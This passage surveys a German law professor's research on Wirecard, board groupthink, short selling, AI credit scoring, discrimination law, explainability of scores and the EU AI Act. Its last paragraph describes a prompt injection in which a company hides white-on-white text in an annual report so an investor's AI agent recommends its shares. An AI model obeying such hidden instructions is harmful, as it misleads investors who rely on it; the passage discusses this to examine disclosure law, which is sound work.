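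Her other papers from 2021 dealt with control of the companies themselves. She wrote a chapter on how the controls on listed companies and other companies of public interest fit together. She and eleven other scholars also proposed ways to strengthen corporate governance. In 2022, she and the Austrian law professor Martin Winner compared Wirecard with Commerzialbank Mattersburg, a small Austrian bank that had collapsed in the same summer as Wirecard.

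By 2023 she was studying the psychology of boards. *Gruppendenken und Corporate Governance* uses Wirecard to illustrate groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to put agreement before critical examination. A director who doubts a figure may say nothing because no one else has objected, and the others then take this silence as reassurance. If this is what went wrong, giving boards more duties will not help much unless members also become more willing to disagree. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, since outsiders rarely learn what directors privately doubted.

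Langenbucher had already written about activist short sellers in 2019, with Daniel Hau and Jasper Wentz, asking how far the idea of efficient markets should guide the law. Her 2021 article with Pelizzon, *Short Selling – On Ethics, Politics, and Culture*, covers the wider debate over short selling. Defenders say that short sellers bring bad news into the share price, while critics accuse them of spreading rumours and profiting from other people's losses. Wirecard strengthened the defenders' case because some of the company's most persistent doubters were short sellers.

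A 2021 German law ended the private panel's role and gave BaFin sole responsibility for examining listed companies' accounts. This fits the study's finding that the oversight of financial reporting needed reform, but many people demanded reform after the scandal, so this alone does not prove that Langenbucher and her co-authors influenced the law.

### On BaFin's council at the time

Langenbucher was a member of BaFin's Administrative Council when Wirecard collapsed and when she published these papers. The short-selling ban had expired in April 2019, a month before she joined the council. The council had no power to order an examination of Wirecard's accounts. It could have asked BaFin's president about the company, but its meetings are not public.

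The author's note under her blog comment discloses the seat but does not discuss the overlap. It misleadingly calls her a member of BaFin's "Board of Directors", although a separate directorate runs the authority. The seat is relevant to weighing her diagnosis. She included the market supervisor among those that had failed, which does not suggest she was shielding BaFin, but she also spread the blame well beyond it.

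### Seats in industry

Langenbucher has been on the advisory board of the insurance group Alte Leipziger–Hallesche since 2015. In August 2021 she joined the scientific advisory board of Deutsche Kreditmarkt-Standards, which deals with standards for the German credit market. Both dates come from her CVs. These positions are relevant because she writes about lending and credit scoring and because BaFin supervises insurers, but they don't show that either organisation influenced her work.

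From 2011 to 2018, she also sat on the scientific advisory board of Deutsches Aktieninstitut, an association that promotes share ownership and represents listed companies. Since 2011 she has belonged to a law and business group at the Stifterverband, a non-profit that funds research and education. Law professors and the chief lawyers of DAX companies support doctoral students through the group. Langenbucher has chaired the group's selection committee since June 2019.

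## 2018 to 2026: from digital finance to AI in lending and company boards

Langenbucher's work on digital technology began in 2018 with a long German article on the move from cash to virtual currencies and a shorter one on initial coin offerings, in which a company raises funds by selling digital tokens. In 2019 she and Jennifer d'Hoir wrote about French and German regulation of digital assets. IMFS's publication list has two works from 2020 on AI in lending: an article on a legal framework for AI-based credit scoring, and a German chapter with Johannes Adolff on the path from credit bureaus to AI.

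Credit scoring uses data to estimate, as a number, how likely a person is to repay a loan. It combines two of Langenbucher's older subjects, bank customers and the use of other disciplines' findings in law. Lawyers have to decide what a lender may do with a statistical prediction, much as they had to decide what to do with the economists' idea of a rational investor. This continuity is visible in her publications, but it doesn't explain why she took up AI when she did.

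SAFE founded Langenbucher's LawLab on 1 November 2021. According to SAFE's *LawLab*, the lab mainly runs workshops with universities abroad, along with events for people from politics and regulation. The German Research Foundation has funded her work through the "Fair Scoring" project. The LawLab's news for 2025 includes a report on AI and economic policymaking by a panel of experts for the G7 governments, but the entry lists no role for Langenbucher.

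In 2022 Langenbucher and Patrick Corcoran published a study of Upstart, an American online lender whose model uses applicants' education and job history as well as their credit records. Upstart is also the main example in her most detailed paper on AI in lending.

### A borrower moves to New York

The short version of *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI*, which Langenbucher published on an Oxford law blog in 2023, starts with what a lender doesn't know about a borrower. She imagines moving to New York. Her bank at home has lent to her for years and knows that she repays. A New York bank would want a utility bill, a phone contract or a record of payments to an American company, and she has none of these. The bank may turn her away even though she is a safe borrower, because finding out more would cost more than the loan would earn.

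Machine learning and new kinds of data lower that cost. The New York bank might accept a record of online payments instead of the utility bill. Langenbucher's full paper, *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* (2023), collects evidence that models find some of these overlooked borrowers. Berg and colleagues studied ten simple digital traces that customers left at a German online shop. The difference in default rates between Apple and Android users was as large as the difference between people with a median credit score and people at the 80th percentile. The American consumer finance regulator found that Upstart's model approved 27% more borrowers than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 16% lower on average. This finding came from a simulation based on data that Upstart supplied.

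Bartlett and colleagues found that Latinx and African American borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest on home purchase loans than their credit risk explained. On fintech platforms, the gap was 0.053 points.

Langenbucher describes how a model can learn to disadvantage a group. If lenders used to charge one group predatory rates and many of its members defaulted because of them, a model that only counts defaults will rate the whole group as risky. It also can't learn from wrongful refusals. If medical software overlooks a melanoma, the patient may return a year later and reveal the error, but a rejected applicant never gets the chance to show that she would have repaid.

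### Why discrimination law fits badly

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race, for example by paying women less. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Denying bonuses to part-time workers may be indirect discrimination if most of them are women. American law calls similar concepts disparate treatment and disparate impact.

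According to Langenbucher, both concepts assume that a decision consists of separate "building blocks". A court removes one and asks whether the outcome would have been different. She tests this on three hypothetical lenders.

A lender that includes the applicant's sex among many other variables discriminates directly, even if sex is only one factor and helps predict default. In *Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court held this unlawful, and the EU's Court of Justice later rejected a similar argument from insurers.

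Another lender leaves sex out but deliberately picks variables that closely track it. Courts have sometimes treated such a variable as the characteristic itself. American courts did so when lenders used neighbourhood as a cover for race in refusing mortgages, and a British court did so when a town based its swimming pool prices on pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Such cases were rare because few neutral facts match a protected characteristic so closely.

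Langenbucher worries most about a lender that lets the model choose from a huge number of variables, knowing that it may find stand-ins for sex or race but not asking for them. In the language of the American courts, this lender acts "in spite of" the effect on a protected group and not "because of" it, so most scholars would not call this direct discrimination. Langenbucher doesn't want to make intent the test, because borrowers would then have to prove what a lender was thinking when a model made the choice.

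Indirect discrimination looks more promising because it does not require intent. But besides showing unequal results, the claimant must identify the rule or practice that caused them. In *Griggs* (1971), Black workers could point to an intelligence test that their employer used to fill manual jobs.

The equivalent of that test is much harder to find in a scoring model. Suppose a model uses an applicant's university, postcode, employer and shopping habits. If the developers remove the university and retrain the model, the other three variables may carry the same information and produce the same refusals. The same may happen if they remove any one of the others instead. If they remove all four, nothing remains of the lender's model.

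An experiment on Upstart by the Student Borrower Protection Center, an American non-profit, had this problem. The center submitted loan applications that were identical except for the college. The applicant from Howard University, a historically Black institution, faced higher fees and interest than the one from New York University. Langenbucher objects that the test did not show what the model would have decided without any information on colleges.

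A claimant could instead call the whole model the harmful practice. Langenbucher argues that the court would then need to know what would have happened without the model, and that a fully automated lender has no other procedure for comparison. This is the least convincing step in her argument, because a court could compare the model with an ordinary credit score, as the regulator did with Upstart. She grants that this comparison is not unreasonable, but objects that it makes the old score the standard, and that discrimination law is about how one group fares relative to another, not about whether everyone does better than before. A court could meet the second objection by comparing the gap between groups under the model with the gap under the old score.

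### Can existing law reach the models?

In their 2022 article, *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue that direct discrimination law can cover more cases. Langenbucher responds in her footnotes. By her account, they hold that European law, unlike American law, covers unintentional direct discrimination, and that an algorithm may discriminate directly by using a "perfect proxy" for a protected characteristic. They find it startling that a lender can know that its model produces unequal results and still escape a claim of direct discrimination.

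Langenbucher replies that the two legal systems are closer than this suggests, since the employer in *Manhart* lost even though it had no wish to harm women. She treats the swimming pool case as a narrow exception and says the three scholars offer no clear new test. She also argues that lenders will often know that default rates differ between groups, and that if this knowledge were enough for liability, a more accurate model would be more likely to be illegal.

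Her last point is strong if the model measures risk correctly, but weaker if the unequal results come from bad data or past predatory lending, which she considers a serious danger. The two sides also disagree less about stand-ins than they seem to. The swimming pool case would seem to cover any combination of variables that identifies women as reliably as pensionable age did, and Langenbucher expects AI to produce many such combinations.

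### Regulating the lending process

Langenbucher would rely more on financial regulation and less on lawsuits brought after a lender refuses a loan. Lenders and developers would have to check the quality of their data and models. Borrowers could correct wrong data and learn why a lender refused them. She cites the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. Legislators would also have to deal with personalised pricing, in which a lender charges more to people who are unlikely to compare offers.

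She calls this outline preliminary and admits that quality checks can fail. Her example is an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It measured illness by a patient's yearly health costs. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be much sicker to qualify. People had chosen the misleading variable, and outside researchers found the mistake. Such mistakes are harder to find when the model selects the variables.

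In October 2023, the EU adopted a directive that includes a rule against discrimination in consumer lending. Langenbucher's view does not seem to have softened, since she titled her 2025 chapter on the rule "The surprising Impotence of Anti-Discrimination Law in the Age of AI".

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a private company that holds data on 68 million Germans and sells scores to banks, landlords and phone companies. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether SCHUFA's scores fall under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the bank made the decision.

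Langenbucher explained the ruling a day later in *The European Court of Justice Tightens the Requirements for Credit Scoring*. The Court held that producing a score is a "decision" if the score is of paramount importance to the lender. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. If scoring had not counted as a decision, the law would have left a gap, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not have made the decision. The Court also read Article 22 as a ban that applies even if the consumer does not invoke it. The ban has exceptions for contracts that require automated decisions, for explicit consent, and for national laws with suitable safeguards. The Court left the German court to decide whether Germany's law on scoring qualified for the last of these.

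Langenbucher thought the practical effect would depend on the words "paramount importance". SCHUFA had already encouraged its clients to consider enough other factors to keep the score below that threshold. She also pointed to a brief remark that consumers have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The ruling didn't settle whether this meant the main reasons for a refusal or details of the method. She doubted that companies with opaque AI models could often provide it.

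### How to explain a score

The Court dealt with that question in February 2025. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of a poor score from Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the scoring company must explain to the customer, in a form she can understand, how it used her data to reach the result. If the company wants to protect a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

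Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Explainability*, a SAFE paper that Langenbucher co-wrote, examine whether current methods can deliver this. In a simple model, anyone can read how much weight each variable has. Complex models often predict better, and may help young people or migrants with short credit histories, but they need a separate tool to explain them afterwards. A common one, SHAP, divides the difference between a person's score and the average among that person's characteristics. In the paper's example, the average is 650 and Alice scores 720:

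720 = 650 + 30 (high income) + 20 (low debt for her income) + 25 (no late payments) + 10 (long credit history) − 10 (new account) − 5 (high use of available credit)

The sum is correct, but the individual numbers depend on the group SHAP compares Alice with. A bank could choose a group that makes the effect of her sex look small. Alice also can't use the numbers to work out how to improve her score, because the 30 points for income don't mean that a higher income would raise it.

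Other tools identify changes that would have led to a different result. Bob, whose score of 640 is too low for a loan, might pass 700 by raising his income from 40,000 to 60,000, or by reducing his credit use from 85% to 30% of his limit. If several such explanations are correct, a bank can pick one that puts the responsibility on Bob and leave out one that would reveal unlawful treatment.

A regional court in Bayreuth has ordered a credit bureau to disclose what a customer's score would have been without each piece of data. This calculation resembles the removal test that Langenbucher criticised in discrimination cases, and it has the same weakness. If two pieces of data carry similar information, removing either one may hardly change the score, and the customer may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

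Bauer and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary that would hold the scoring models and training data in confidence. It would send borrowers a report on their own score and supervisors a report on the whole model. Lenders could no longer choose the most convenient explanation, and their trade secrets would stay protected. The intermediary could be a public agency, which might be slow, or a business, which would need outside checks if the lenders paid it. Either way, its reports would still only approximate what the model does. The proposal is untested, and Bauer and colleagues recommend starting with pilot programmes.

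### The AI Act is late

Langenbucher's plan for quality control relies heavily on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The Act classes scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk and imposes duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. When the European Commission proposed the delay, Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch warned in Euronews (2025) that it would harm consumers, for example when a biased model denied them a loan. Until the duties apply, borrowers must rely largely on the GDPR and on consumer credit and discrimination law.

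In her 2023 paper, which was based on a draft of the Act, Langenbucher expected banking supervisors to enforce it for the AI that banks use in lending, and other authorities to enforce it for scoring agencies, which are not banks. Two authorities could therefore be responsible for parts of the same loan decision. The 2026 amendment clarifies the powers of the EU's AI Office, but EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists financial institutions among the areas where national authorities remain responsible. In 2025, Langenbucher wrote a short article on the design of these authorities with Ann-Katrin Kaufhold, her co-author on BaFin's independence.

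In June 2026 she wrote about private "AI gatekeepers", firms that assess whether companies comply with AI rules. According to SAFE, she opposed subjecting them to the strict liability of gatekeepers in financial markets and preferred specific rules on transparency and governance. That year she and Howell Jackson also published a comparison of how the United States and the EU regulate new technology in finance. It covers both digital assets and AI, connecting her work since 2020 with her earlier articles on virtual currencies.

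### AI in the boardroom

Directors also have to decide how far to trust a model they can't explain. Under the business judgment rule, they are not liable for a decision that turns out badly if they could reasonably believe that they had adequate information and were acting in the company's interest. Suppose a board buys a competitor because an AI system predicts savings that never materialise. A human adviser could have explained the forecast and answered questions about it. If the system can't, the directors may not have had adequate information. But if such systems come to predict better than people, a board that ignores them may be badly informed.

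Langenbucher's *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, which the University of Chicago Law Review published in November 2024, takes its title from this rule. The year before, she had written about AI in the decisions of German executive boards. Her paper *Ownership and Trust*, which sets out a company law framework for boards that use AI, won the 2025 Cleary Gottlieb prize for the European Corporate Governance Institute's best law working paper. She and Thomas Kremer contributed a chapter on AI and digitalisation to a book of proposals for reforming German stock corporation law.

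These papers followed her work on groupthink at Wirecard. An AI system could help a board by producing a figure that contradicts what the directors want to believe. It could also make groupthink worse if directors treat its answer as one more reason not to object.

Her 2026 chapter with Kevin Bauer is about AI systems that read what companies publish. An investor may use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to read annual reports and suggest trades. A company could hide an instruction to recommend its shares in the report, perhaps in white text on a white page. Computer scientists call this a prompt injection. It is awkward for disclosure law, which has assumed a human reader, because a person would not see the instruction.
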